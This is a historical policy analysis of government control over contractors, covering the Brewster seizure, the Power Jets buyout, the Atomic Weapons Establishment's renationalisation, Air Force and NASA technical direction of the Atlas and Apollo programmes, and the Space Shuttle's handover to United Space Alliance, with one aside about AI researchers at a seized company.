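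Government officials gave up much of their control over contractors when they stopped inspecting methods, split responsibility between companies and accepted ratings that the operators had in effect written themselves. The government still owns the plants and laboratories, so it could reverse these choices by changing its instructions and hiring engineers. It could also stop using operating companies altogether, as Britain did at its Atomic Weapons Establishment in 2021, but it would still need officials who could judge whether the work was sound.

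## Three government takeovers: Brewster, Power Jets and the Atomic Weapons Establishment

Britain's Ministry of Defence ended private operation of the Atomic Weapons Establishment after years of late and expensive building work. Governments had also taken over struggling or strategically important companies during the Second World War. The US Navy seized the plants of Brewster Aeronautical, an aircraft maker, and the British government bought Power Jets, which developed Britain's first jet engine. In each case the government was already the company's main customer and had considerable power over it, so it is easier to see what a change of owner or manager added.

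### Brewster: 32 days of government possession

Brewster began as a coachbuilder and later made bodies for expensive cars. In 1932 it became the Brewster Aeronautical Corporation and started building aircraft, mainly for the US Navy. Its F2A Buffalo was the first modern monoplane naval fighter, but its later designs failed. The conference paper *The Brewster Aeronautical Corporation* lists bad management, poor engineering, corruption, labour trouble and suspected sabotage at the company.

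The Navy first tried to change Brewster's management without seizing the company. According to an online company history, *Brewster Aeronautical Corporation* (2018), the Navy eased out the company's head, Jimmy Work, and installed George Chapline as president, hoping to speed up production. But the Navy did not have enough influence to keep Chapline in charge. Work regained control early in 1942, shortly before he faced a $10 million lawsuit over financial misconduct.

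On 18 April 1942 President Roosevelt issued an executive order, *Possession and operation of plants of Brewster Aeronautical Corporation* (1942). The Navy put G. C. Westervelt, the head of its own aircraft factory, in charge of the plants, and in mid-May it appointed a new board. On 20 May Roosevelt told the Navy to give the plants back because he now found that the company would run them in a way consistent with the war effort. *Under Private Operation* (1942), a report of the return in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, gave unsatisfactory output as the reason for the seizure.

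The Navy took Brewster's plants but did not nationalise the company. Shareholders still owned it and continued to elect its managers. The Navy gained the power to remove Work and choose the next board before leaving.

That was not enough to make Brewster a good aircraft maker. Time reported that when the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser later stepped down as head of the company, shareholders had to elect its seventh management in three years. The magazine credited Kaiser with finally getting Brewster into production, which suggests that output remained poor long after the seizure. Kaiser announced that the company was making money after two years of losses. His success may mean that an able manager mattered more than a month of government possession, though the profit claim was his own and profit is only a rough guide to output.

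Two days after the shareholders met, the Navy halved Brewster's only remaining contract, which was for Corsair fighters. It cancelled the rest on 1 July 1944. Brewster built the Corsair under licence from Vought, its designer, and delivered 735 of them. Vought and Goodyear each built thousands.

In April 1942, four months after Pearl Harbor, the Navy needed every aircraft factory it could get, and cancelling Brewster's contracts would have hurt the Navy as well as the company. By 1944 other companies were making the same aircraft, so the Navy could use cancellation as a sanction without hurting itself. The seizure had contributed nothing to this change. Brewster reported a large loss in October 1944 and decided to close. Its shareholders dissolved it in April 1946.

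### Power Jets: how the state forced a sale

Frank Whittle was a Royal Air Force officer when two former officers proposed a company to develop his idea for a jet engine. The company, Power Jets, started work in 1936, and the Air Ministry let Whittle work there six hours a week as chief engineer. According to The Spectator (1951), the ministry later made small grants and in July 1939 decided to pay for all further work.

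The state also had rights in the invention. Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, told Parliament that the Air Ministry had let Whittle dispose of his invention on certain conditions, one of which was that the Crown could use it free of charge if required (Hansard, 1944).

Britain's first jet-powered flight took place on 15 May 1941, but Rover, the car company that had taken on production, found it difficult to make engines in quantity. According to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, the arrangement had clearly failed by the end of that year. Rover could not deliver parts of production quality, and Whittle complained that its engineers thought they knew better than his. Early in 1942 he ordered six engines from Rolls-Royce. At the start of 1943 Rover handed all its jet work and facilities to Rolls-Royce as part of a swap.

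That October, Cripps told Whittle that he intended to nationalise Power Jets but none of the other companies working on jets, according to *Power Jets a brief resumé*. He wanted a national research centre for gas turbines, the family of engines that includes the jet. In April 1944 he told Parliament that labour and materials were too scarce to build a new centre. He said he had therefore told the directors that the government would soon take back the state-funded factory they were using. He recognised that this would leave the company inactive until the end of the war, according to Hansard, and offered to buy it out instead.

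The directors had little to bargain with. Cripps told them in December 1943 that the Treasury would pay no more than £100,000. The ministry then offered £135,000 and refused to let an arbitrator set the price, and the directors reluctantly accepted. The private shareholders received £135,563 10s. Whittle got none of it, because he had already offered to surrender his shares to the state. When an MP said that many of the smaller shareholders thought the terms unfair, Cripps declined to reconsider them. According to Hansard, he replied that the directors had negotiated the terms and the shareholders would be able to vote on them.

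Government ownership of the American weapons plants often gave officials little say over how contractors did the work. At Power Jets, however, a minister was able to force a sale because the government owned the factory and the company had nowhere else to work in wartime.

It is harder to judge whether the price was unfair. The government refused arbitration, which suggests that its bargaining position determined the price more than any valuation did. But the state had paid for the factory and most of the work done there. Grace's Guide adds that Power Jets could no longer earn a realistic income, since almost every engine company was by then producing its own designs.

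Cripps did not use the purchase to create a state monopoly. He told MPs that several private firms were already developing jet engines under government contracts, in facilities largely supplied by the government. According to Hansard, these firms would receive the state company's research results to supplement their own. *World War to Cold War* (Nahum, 2002) places the Whittle engine within wider plans, strongly influenced by Cripps, to reorganise the huge wartime aircraft industry. On that view, the government was arranging who would do research and who would manufacture, and it already had access to the invention.

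### The resignations of 1946

The ministry renamed its purchase Power Jets (Research and Development). Early in 1946 the government turned the company into the National Gas Turbine Establishment, which would do research but not make production engines. Whittle and much of his team resigned that year.

The company's chairman, Harold Roxbee Cox, apparently saw less cause for alarm, though he had an obvious interest in playing down its problems. Cranfield University's *World War II*, a list of his papers, includes an April 1946 letter that mentions exaggeration in the news of Power Jets' problems.

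People who leave a company take tacit knowledge with them, the skills that a team has but hasn't written down. Engineers can file drawings and test results, but they also remember which repairs have failed and which small departures from a drawing will ruin a part. Rover's difficulties suggest that such knowledge mattered for early jets. Rover was an experienced manufacturer working with the inventor's company, yet it could not make good enough parts. Rolls-Royce, which had made aircraft engines for decades, completed a 100-hour test of Whittle's W2B engine a few months after taking over from Rover. Bad relations between Rover and Power Jets probably explain some of the difference.

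The engineers who resigned in 1946 had been designing and testing complete jet engines longer than anyone else in Britain. The government kept their records and equipment but lost their judgement about what to try next. Nobody can measure that loss, because it consists largely of engines the team might have designed.

By then, British jet development did not depend on Power Jets' engineers. Rolls-Royce had been working on Whittle's engines since 1942, and its competitors had their own designs. The University of Cambridge's *Frank Whittle* records that responsibility for developing the jet engine passed to Rolls-Royce, Armstrong Siddeley and American manufacturers. Government contracts had therefore helped spread much of what Power Jets knew to other companies before the state bought the firm. The loss fell mainly on the government, because many of the engineers who could have checked what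 the engine makers told it had left within two years of the purchase.

The engineers may have left more because of the new limits on their work than because of the change of owner, since most had stayed through almost two years of state ownership. Wartime labour controls weaken this evidence, because they made it difficult to leave a job before 1945. Still, anyone citing Power Jets to predict that AI researchers would leave a seized company should note that the state had also taken away the work these engineers wanted to do.

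### The Atomic Weapons Establishment under private operation

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads at two sites in Berkshire, Aldermaston and Burghfield. In 1993 the Ministry of Defence adopted a GOCO arrangement like the American one and brought in Hunting-BRAE. In 1999, after a competition, it awarded a 25-year contract to AWE Management Ltd. By 2020 Lockheed Martin held 51 per cent of that company, and Jacobs and Serco held 24.5 per cent each. AWE Management's subsidiary, AWE plc, employed the staff and ran the sites, which the ministry continued to own.

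In July 2019 the ministry used a contract clause that let it consider other ways of managing AWE. In November 2020 the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, credited the existing arrangements with bringing stability but announced that AWE would return to direct government ownership (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2020). The transfer took place on 1 July 2021. The Ministry of Defence's *AWE plc transferred to the MOD* lists the aims as a stronger relationship with the company, better management of the warhead programme and value for money.

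Those reasons could apply to almost any reorganisation. Tom Plant and Matthew Harries were more direct in *No Go for GOCO*, a commentary published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, the week of the announcement. They concluded that the ministry no longer thought the GOCO model was working, and noted that officials and AWE staff had complained about it for years. Three large building projects had gone badly. One, a uranium facility called Pegasus, was due to enter service in 2016, but the ministry paused it before construction began, according to Defense News.

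### Why MENSA cost so much

MENSA, at Burghfield, is a facility for assembling and dismantling warheads. The ministry approved it in 2011 at a cost of £734 million and expected it to enter service in 2017. By October 2019 the forecast cost had risen to £1,806 million and completion had slipped to 2023, a delay of 6.3 years. The National Audit Office's *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020) contains the ministry's breakdown of the increase.

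| Main cause | Added cost (£ million) | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|
| Construction started before requirements or designs were clear | 399 | 37% |
| Changes to project management or commercial approach | 150 | 14% |
| Extra fees to the main contractor | 97 | 9% |
| Contractors' failures on time or quality | 87 | 8% |
| Other | 339 | 32% |
| Total | 1,072 | 100% |

These figures are inexact because the "other" category is so large, and the ministry sorted the costs itself. But the ministry had no obvious reason to understate its contractor's share of the blame, and it attributed far more of the increase to starting too early than to the contractor.

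It started early because it wanted the building by a fixed date. AWE and the nuclear safety regulator had also split the project into four stages for approval, so engineers designed the mechanical and electrical systems separately from the building that would contain them, and the two designs did not match. The ministry and AWE then took three years to agree on a smaller project.

The extra fees came from a badly written contract. When the ministry ran short of money in a given year, it postponed some of the work. The contract counted the postponed spending as a saving, and AWE received a share of it. The ministry also kept paying AWE's management fees during the delay. AWE therefore earned more from delays that the ministry's own budget decisions had partly caused.

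Both AWE and the ministry had poor information about the project. AWE did not supervise its subcontractors adequately, which led to misleading progress reports. The ministry had placed MENSA inside a £20 billion warhead programme, where officials found it hard to see the project's own budget. They did not notice poor progress until late 2013 and did not understand the full scale of the problem until 2015. The ministry acknowledged that neither it nor the site operators had the skills to challenge the regulators over safety requirements. As a result, AWE produced needlessly complex designs, including over-engineered blast doors.

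Private operation cannot have been the only cause, because the ministry had made the same mistake before it brought in a contractor. In 1987, when the state ran the weapons establishment directly, auditors found that the ministry had awarded contracts for buildings before designing the equipment for them. It had been trying to meet the timetable for the Trident missile programme, and costs rose significantly.

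The ministry also began to fix some of the problems without changing the owner. In 2016 it rewrote the contract and set up a Defence Nuclear Organisation to supervise the work more directly. AWE hired the construction company Costain to manage MENSA in 2017, and by October 2019 the building was finished, although it still needed equipment and regulatory approval. But an independent review in 2017 found the new contract poorly suited to a long construction project, and another in 2018 found gaps in the Defence Nuclear Organisation's commercial, financial and technical staff.

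### What changed in 2021

The takeover gave the ministry the operating company, along with the residual control rights that a GOCO contractor holds during its contract. AWE's chief executive now answers to the ministry's Chief of Defence Nuclear. The private shareholders used to oversee the board under contract, but the ministry and UK Government Investments (UKGI), which manages state shareholdings, now do so, according to UKGI's *Atomic Weapons Establishment*.

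Much of the old structure survived. AWE still works under a contract with the ministry, employs the workforce and holds the nuclear site licences, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation explains. Because the same company kept doing the same work, staff did not have to join a new organisation, which reduced the risk that AWE would lose tacit knowledge as Power Jets had. This did not guarantee good relations with the staff. Their union, Prospect, called the transfer "a shambles from start to finish" in *Transfer of AWE back into public ownership has been a shambles* (2021) and complained that AWE had failed to consult its workforce properly.

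Plant and Harries had warned that new ownership would not give the ministry the expertise it lacked. The ministry relied heavily on specialists on loan from AWE, so some of the customer's advisers came from its supplier. Plant and Harries thought renationalisation could still be an improvement if the government knew what it wanted from greater control.

The record since then is mixed. AWE reported in its accounts for the year to March 2025 that Aldermaston had returned to a routine level of attention from the safety regulator. This is progress after more than a decade of closer attention than normal, although management improvements that began in 2016 may explain some of it.

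Financial records were a serious weakness. The ministry could not give auditors enough evidence to support £6.1 billion of AWE assets in its 2024–25 accounts. Some spending from as far back as 2007, including money spent on MENSA, had been wrongly recorded as the cost of building assets. Officials told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that about 85 per cent of the overstatement came from early feasibility work. They had since found evidence for most of the £6.1 billion and expected to write some of it off. These problems did not mean that money or nuclear material had disappeared.

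The ministry's finance director attributed the late discovery to the 2021 transfer, which had brought in complicated financial links and old processes that nobody had tested sufficiently. That explanation is fair for the first year or two but less convincing for accounts drawn up almost four years after the takeover. The committee called the failure "completely unacceptable", according to the UK Defence Journal. Public ownership put these assets on the ministry's own balance sheet, where government auditors eventually challenged them, but by then the ministry had owned the company for years without knowing whether a large part of its accounts was right.

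Parliament has gained less than Plant and Harries hoped. They had expected more openness, partly because AWE would come under the Freedom of Information Act. In March 2026 the committee's chairman said that there had been no real scrutiny of nuclear matters for two years. Three months later the UK government announced in *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* that it had agreed to seek a new House of Commons committee to examine nuclear spending and programmes.

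### The takeovers by the six tests

| Test | Brewster, 1942 | Power Jets, 1944 | AWE, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Increased. The Navy ran the plants for a month and chose the next board. | Increased. The government could decide what the company worked on. | Increased. The state now appoints the board. |
| Information | Probably better during the seizure, with little sign of a lasting gain. | Little change, since the government already paid for the work. | Better access to the accounts, but slow use of it. |
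| Competence | No lasting change in the company's weak management. | A gain in 1944, largely lost in 1946. | No direct change. The ministry still had to recruit its own experts. |
| Custody | The Navy held the plants briefly. | Little change. The state already owned the factory and could use the invention. | No change. The ministry already owned the sites. |
| Replaceability | No change. It depended on Vought and Goodyear. | No change. Other engine makers were already at work. | The ministry can replace the directors, but it gave up competition between operators. |
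| Usable sanctions | No change. Cancellation was a customer's ordinary right. | Little change. The threat to take back the factory came before the purchase. | Dismissal of directors replaced most financial penalties, which would now fall on a state-owned company. |

AWE is a harder case than either wartime company because no other organisation in Britain can make a nuclear warhead. The Navy could buy its Corsairs from Vought and Goodyear, and British ministers could rely on Rolls-Royce for jet engines. But the ministry cannot credibly threaten to take warhead work elsewhere, whoever owns AWE.

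## Ballistic missiles and Apollo: private companies under close technical direction

Convair, a private company in San Diego, built the Atlas, America's first intercontinental ballistic missile, but US Air Force officers and advisers decided how large the missile should be, how many engines it needed and which other companies would work on it. NASA later exercised similar control over the companies that built the Apollo spacecraft. Both agencies relied on engineers who could check a contractor's work and order changes. The Air Force hired another company to supply most of these engineers, while NASA employed many of its own.

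### Why Convair did not lead the Atlas project

Hydrogen bomb tests in the early 1950s convinced American scientists that they would soon have warheads small enough for a missile. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann called for "a radical reorganization" of the Atlas project, which Convair had started in 1946. That August, Brigadier General Bernard Schriever took command of a new Air Force office near Los Angeles that would run Atlas.

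Schriever hired the company Ramo-Wooldridge as systems integrator and gave Convair and the other manufacturers separate contracts for their parts of the missile. He could have made Convair the prime contractor, responsible for the whole missile and free to choose subcontractors, but according to *The USAF and the Culture of Innovation*, an official history, he thought this would give the Air Force too little leverage. He also objected that Convair was keeping the guidance and electronics work for itself, despite having little experience in either. But he did not believe the Air Force had the expertise to manage the project itself, and civil service salaries were too low to attract people who did.

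Ramo-Wooldridge was about a year old. Its founders, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, had come from Hughes Aircraft, a leading supplier of military electronics. The company had handled the paperwork for von Neumann's committee, and Trevor Gardner, the Air Force official who helped set up that committee, had known Ramo for years. The historian Edmund Beard thought Gardner's support had settled the choice of Ramo-Wooldridge in advance.

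One of the company's first studies did much to justify its role. Convair's nose cone would have become so hot on re-entering the atmosphere that engineers could not test the design in a laboratory. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers found that a blunt nose would stay cooler and weigh about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. The lighter nose needed a smaller rocket, so the missile's planned weight fell from 460,000 pounds to 240,000 and its engines from five to three.

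### Technical direction step by step

In July 1954 Donald Quarles, a senior defence official, set out two possible roles for Ramo-Wooldridge. It could be a small advisory staff, with an aircraft company responsible for the missile, or it could direct the engineering itself and grow as large as the work required. The account comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee* (1960). The Air Force chose the second role. Its officers kept control of military policy, contracts and money, while Ramo-Wooldridge directed the technical work in roughly this order:

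1. Its engineers studied the missile as a whole and set the main requirements for each part.
2. They assessed which companies could build the parts, and Air Force officers chose among them.
3. Contractors filed progress reports every week and every month. Ramo-Wooldridge chaired a formal monthly meeting and then issued "technical directives", which told contractors what to change.
4. Schriever's officers reviewed the directives, and a procurement office beside them turned them into contract changes.
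5. Ramo-Wooldridge checked the contractors' designs and calculations. It found, for example, that the Martin Company had chosen a poor flight path for the Titan, a second missile, and added 600 miles to its range.

According to Air Force/Space Digest (1964), Ramo-Wooldridge gave technical advice on bids but had no say in the final selection. The official history still calls its role a serious and possibly illegal departure from the rules, which reserved control of the selection for government officials. If the officials could not judge the bids themselves, the company may have made some of these choices in practice.

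Schriever's staff also visited the plants. His technical deputy, Charles Terhune, suspected that Convair was behind schedule and took a group of officers and Ramo-Wooldridge experts there with 50 questions. When the answers seemed superficial, he kept the group there for a second week and returned with 40 findings. Convair's president said he did not know whether the findings were true, but told his managers to go through each one until they had a good answer.

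The system was much weaker at tracking money. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers often preferred to persuade contractors in person and issued written directives only as a last resort. Contractors therefore changed designs with no record in their contracts. When procurement officers began to negotiate final terms, they discovered large cost overruns that no budget covered. A committee concluded in June 1956 that almost everyone had cared more about working fast than about following regulations. Schriever resisted new rules, but in November he agreed to submit cost estimates with technical directives.

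Schriever also had to get decisions from within the government. In 1955 his programme needed 38 approvals or agreements from different parts of the Air Force and the Defense Department, and issuing a contract for an industrial facility took an average of 251 days. That November the Secretary of Defense let him take a single annual plan to a special committee and bypass the usual Air Force commands, which freed him from the kind of divided authority that later hampered nuclear weapons officials. By 1958 the wait for facilities had fallen to 43 days.

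### Why Ramo-Wooldridge could not build the missiles

Ramo-Wooldridge saw its rivals' designs, judged their abilities and helped write the requirements they had to meet. If it had also sold missile parts, it could have written requirements that suited its own products. Schriever's office therefore recommended in August 1954 that the company remain ineligible to develop or produce the missile or any of its components. An Air Force memo of February 1955 confirmed the ban on making hardware.

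The aircraft industry objected to Ramo-Wooldridge's role. Convair had continued Atlas with its own money after the Air Force cancelled the project in 1948, and it had expected to lead the work. Backed by the industry's trade association, it complained that Ramo-Wooldridge was delaying production with endless studies and reducing competition. Schriever replied that separate contracts had increased competition, because electronics companies could now bid directly to the Air Force. Convair and other contractors refused for a time to put Ramo-Wooldridge on the distribution list for required documents. In April 1955, the Air Force's representative at Convair's plant reported that the company had deliberately misled his officers.

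Ramo-Wooldridge's fast growth strengthened its critics' case. It received about $25,000 from the programme in the period ending June 1954 and $10.1 million in the year ending June 1956. In 1958 it merged with Thompson Products, a manufacturer that had invested in it, to form TRW. The part that directed the missile work became a subsidiary called Space Technology Laboratories (STL). Internal barriers between STL and its parent did not stop complaints that TRW had an unfair advantage, according to Astronautics Now. TRW also disliked the arrangement because it limited the hardware contracts the company could bid for.

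In September 1959 a House of Representatives report recommended turning STL into a non-profit institution. A committee chaired by Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology reviewed the same question for the U.S. Air Force. It praised the speed and quality of the missile work but found that STL had grown "far beyond what was originally contemplated". It recommended that a contractor with a privileged position not compete with industry, even on experimental systems. The new organisation would help with early planning, outline designs, judging proposals and monitoring progress. Manufacturers or specialist management companies would eventually take over the detailed direction of each project, since several now seemed capable.

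The non-profit Aerospace Corporation opened in June 1960 to do this advisory work. It could not profit from steering contracts towards itself, but the people running a non-profit can still want more staff and a larger budget. In notes attached to its report, Millikan's committee pointed out that only the Air Force could limit the corporation's size, by limiting the work it assigned. The Air Force still could not direct such projects without outside experts.

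### The Bell Report and the competent buyer

David Bell, President Kennedy's budget director, examined this dependence across the government in an April 1962 report. According to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), he recommended that the government continue to rely heavily on private contractors, but wanted it to keep enough technical competence that their advice would not become the decision in practice. Aghion and Tirole's model, published 35 years later, describes the same danger.

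Bell found "a serious trend toward eroding the competence" of the government's own research establishments. Contractors contributed to this by competing for the same scarce scientists and engineers, often while the government was funding their work. His remedies included higher salaries, more flexible civil service rules, more authority for laboratory directors, and significant and challenging work for the government's establishments.

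That September, the Defense Science Board (1962), which advises the Pentagon, agreed with most of Bell's conclusions. The following year, the House Committee on Government Operations (1963) held six days of hearings on research contracting and on how the Defense Department and NASA had responded to Bell.

Bell describes what people now call a competent or smart buyer. Such a buyer needs staff who can write sensible requirements, tell a good proposal from a bad one and notice when the work is going wrong, but it doesn't have to be able to make everything it orders. Giving them challenging work matters because engineers who only read other people's reports gradually lose the skill to judge them.

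### Marshall's own workshops

Contractors received between 80 and 90 per cent of NASA's budget in the Apollo years. By 1965 they employed roughly 11 people for every NASA employee, compared with about 30 contractor employees for every federal official in the nuclear weapons complex in 2024. The comparison is rough because many NASA staff did research rather than supervise contractors.

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was in charge of the Saturn rockets. Its leading engineers, under Wernher von Braun, had worked for the Army, which had a long tradition of designing and building weapons in its own arsenals. At NASA they still did some of the work themselves. Marshall's staff helped design the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, and built the first two flight copies of that stage in their own workshops. Boeing built the rest.

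This was expensive, because NASA needed workshops and test stands that partly duplicated those of its contractors. But its engineers knew from direct experience how long such work took and what usually went wrong. If they had tried to weld a large fuel tank themselves, for example, it was harder for a contractor to mislead them about why its tank was late. NASA also stationed staff at the contractors' plants, where they could inspect hardware before it was shipped.

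### Configuration control

NASA took another of its main methods from the missile programme. The early Atlas failed in five of its first eight test flights. In April 1960 one of Schriever's deputies put the true reliability of the missiles at 56 per cent, while the Air Force was telling Congress it was near 80. Engineers traced some of the test failures to missiles that did not match their drawings, because people rushing to fix problems had altered the hardware without recording the changes.

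Their answer was configuration control, under which nobody may change a design without approval. If an engineer raises the voltage of a power supply from 5 volts to 7, every component that uses the supply may have to change too. The engineer therefore has to submit the proposal to a board that represents everyone affected. The board also receives an estimate of the added cost and delay. If the board approves the change, staff update the drawings, the hardware and the contract together. A contractor that makes a change the board has refused has to pay for it.

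The Air Force introduced configuration control on its Minuteman missile in 1959, borrowing heavily from Boeing's aircraft procedures. According to *The USAF and the Culture of Innovation*, Minuteman met its cost and schedule targets. Its solid fuel also helped, because it avoided many of the leaks and pump failures that troubled Atlas. But configuration control let officials see what a decision would cost before they made it, which Schriever's early technical directives had not done. Samuel Phillips, the officer who managed Minuteman, became director of the Apollo programme in 1964 and brought the method with him.

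### The Phillips review of North American Aviation

North American Aviation had an unusually large share of the Apollo work. When its president, Leland Atwood, appeared before a U.S. Senate committee in 1967, the committee introduced the company as prime contractor for the Apollo spacecraft, the second stage of the Saturn V and two of the programme's rocket engines. Grumman built the lunar lander.

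By late 1965 both the spacecraft and the second stage, known as the S-II, were late and over budget. Phillips took a team to the company from 22 November to 6 December and presented its findings on 19 December. The *Phillips Report* (1965) contains a long list of failures:

- The company's estimate for ten S-II stages had more than tripled, and it had put back the delivery of one important test article five times.
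- The managers of the two programmes directly controlled less than half of the people working on them.
- When work fell behind, the company changed its plans to match.
- Company inspectors missed many defects that NASA's inspectors then found.
- Engineers were not following the configuration rules that the company had agreed with NASA.

NASA could therefore see the problems in great detail. George Mueller, who ran its human spaceflight programme, wrote to Atwood on the same day that he had "absolutely no confidence" that the company would meet its future commitments. He also regretted not insisting more strongly 15 months earlier, when he and Atwood had discussed warning signs on the S-II and possibly moving the work to another division of the company. NASA had recognised the danger then but had not got the company to change enough.

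The review's recommendations were mild by comparison. Phillips thought the division had too many employees and a poor structure, but he offered his ideas on organisation only as suggestions, stating in his report that it was "not NASA's intent to dictate solutions". NASA asked for a plan by the end of January 1966 and intended to send the team back in March. It would delay a new incentive contract for the S-II, under which the company's fee would depend on its results, but go ahead with one for the spacecraft. Work after the spacecraft contract would depend on the company's performance.

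NASA had a good reason for restraint. According to the same report, the division expected "step-by-step direction from NASA" and should take more initiative. A customer that gives detailed orders about everything can weaken a contractor's sense of responsibility, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. NASA also had few ways to punish the company without hurting itself. Replacing the spacecraft's builder in 1966 would probably have meant missing President Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline for a Moon landing.

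### The Apollo 1 fire and the changes that followed

On 27 January 1967 a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Investigators could not identify the exact source, but they thought an electrical fault was likely and found deficiencies in design, workmanship and quality control. The cabin contained pure oxygen at high pressure and a lot of flammable material, and its inner hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not escape once the pressure rose.

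Phillips's main report contains nothing about the risk of fire, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo on the review, describes the review as having little direct bearing on the disaster. The fire was therefore not simply the result of a company ignoring his warnings. NASA made some of the most dangerous choices itself. North American had proposed a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for the cabin and a hatch that opened outwards, but NASA rejected both. NASA's competence and close supervision gave it the power to overrule its contractor, even when the contractor was right.

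The poor workmanship is more directly relevant because NASA had identified the problem but had not made sure that the company fixed it. Phillips had found the company's inspection inadequate, and more than a year later investigators still found poor workmanship and weak quality control in the spacecraft that burned.

The officials who ran Apollo also knew far more than the people they answered to. NASA's administrator, James Webb, apparently did not know that the Phillips report existed until after the fire, according to an introduction that NASA published with the documents. A congressional committee praised the review's "professionalism and thoroughness" in a passage that NASA has published, but Congress had not received the findings either.

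After the fire, NASA obtained changes that it had only suggested before. Webb pressed North American to remove Harrison Storms, the head of the division, and replace him with William Bergen, who had introduced project management at the Martin Company in the early 1950s. NASA sent its own team to the plant, under the astronaut Frank Borman, to supervise the redesign. It also replaced its own spacecraft manager, Joseph Shea, with George Low, who chaired a board that had to approve every change to the spacecraft. Engineers removed much of the flammable material and designed a hatch that opened outwards. The first Apollo crew flew in October 1968.

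NASA had much the same legal rights under its contract with North American before the fire as after it. But leaving the company alone would now have been much more politically damaging, and replacing its managers was probably less likely to delay the program, because the spacecraft could not fly until engineers had redesigned it.

### Missiles and Apollo by the six tests

| Test | Ballistic missiles, 1954 to 1960 | Apollo, 1964 to 1969 |
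|---|---|---|
| Authority | Strong, especially after Schriever could bypass the usual approvals. | Strong over design. NASA left the company's management alone until 1967. |
| Information | Good on engineering, poor on cost at first. | Good among programme officials, poor at the top of NASA and in Congress. |
| Competence | Strong, but mostly hired from one company. | Strong, and largely NASA's own. |
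| Custody | The Air Force took delivery of the missiles. | NASA took delivery of the spacecraft and launched it. |
| Replaceability | Fairly good. Titan was a backup for Atlas, and some parts had two suppliers. | Poor for the spacecraft and the S-II. |
| Usable sanctions | The Air Force could move work to a second supplier. | Weak until the fire. |

### Cost and politics

Close technical direction worked at a time when the government was willing to pay almost any price for speed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program*, the missile effort cost roughly $3 million a day, or more than $1 billion a year. Much of this paid for backups, such as a second missile in case the first failed. Some was wasted because the Air Force built factories and bases while engineers were still changing the design, then had to rebuild them. Gardner defended the approach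 by saying, "We have to buy time with money."

Apollo cost even more. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft, puts its funding at more than $2.5 billion in 1965, about half of NASA's budget, and says it was rising above $3 billion a year. Keeping its own engineers and workshops took only a small part of NASA's Apollo money, but such an expense is easier to defend when Congress is generous. NASA later handed much of its direct oversight of the Space Shuttle to contractors, partly to save money.

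Some engineers doubted that outside scientists should have so much authority. Colonel Edward Hall, one of the few Air Force officers with experience of rocket engines, joined Schriever only on condition that Ramo-Wooldridge could not direct him or his contractors. He thought missiles needed practical engineering more than science, and he later persuaded the Air Force to build Minuteman. His success suggests that a buyer's technical staff need direct experience of the product as well as strong scientific qualifications.

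Political support may be harder to reproduce than technical skill. Fear of Soviet missiles led President Eisenhower to make the Air Force programme a top national priority, and Kennedy's deadline gave NASA a goal that few politicians wanted to abandon. The contractors also had little choice of customer. Mueller told Atwood that the spacecraft and the S-II made up 98 per cent of the business of Atwood's division. A company that earned most of its money elsewhere could have refused NASA's demands and lost much less.

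## The Space Shuttle, Future Combat Systems and Deepwater: handing integration to industry

In 1996 NASA gave a single private company the daily running of the Space Shuttle and much of the supervision of that work. The Coast Guard did something similar in 2002 with Deepwater, a plan to replace its ageing ships and aircraft. The Army followed in 2003 with Future Combat Systems (FCS), a plan to replace most of its combat vehicles. The Coast Guard and the Army called the company in charge a lead systems integrator. It integrated the system, hired the suppliers and checked much of their work for the government.

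Unlike Ramo-Wooldridge on the Air Force's missiles, these companies dealt with many suppliers themselves, and they or their owners also sold parts of the system. Much of what the government knew about the work therefore came from a company with money at stake. When the government had few engineers of its own, it could not easily check what the company reported or take the job back.

### The Shuttle contract of 1996

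In the mid-1990s NASA ran the Shuttle through 86 contracts with 56 firms. Its administrator, Daniel Goldin, needed to save money and wanted NASA's engineers to work on exploration instead of routine launches. In March 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It advised NASA to put operations under one business and supervise them much less, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official inquiry into the loss of the Shuttle Columbia.

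NASA's safety advisory panel replied that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton in August that two engineering teams, one from the contractor and one from the government, checked each other's work before every launch. Garcia admitted this was expensive, but he thought it was the main reason for the Shuttle's success and feared NASA was about to abandon it.

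Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, the two largest operations contractors, formed United Space Alliance, each owning half. NASA awarded the company the work without a competition and signed the contract with it on 1 October 1996. The company had to meet safety conditions before it could earn performance fees, and it kept 35 per cent of any savings. NASA still owned the Shuttles and decided whether each one should fly.

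Before the contract, government staff inspected much of the work themselves, an approach NASA called "oversight". Under the contract, NASA moved to "insight", in which staff relied more on reviews, audits and performance figures while the company supervised production and safety. NASA cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half.

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 1996 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
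| NASA employees | 3,781 | 2,596 | 1,718 |
| Contractor employees | 26,310 | 21,029 | 15,744 |
| Contractor employees per NASA employee | 7.0 | 8.1 | 9.2 |

More than half of the fall in NASA's own staff came before the contract took effect, so budget cuts had already caused much of the loss. But the board found that the contract made the loss of skill worse. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over monitoring contractors. NASA came to depend on United Space Alliance and its subcontractors to find, track and solve problems.

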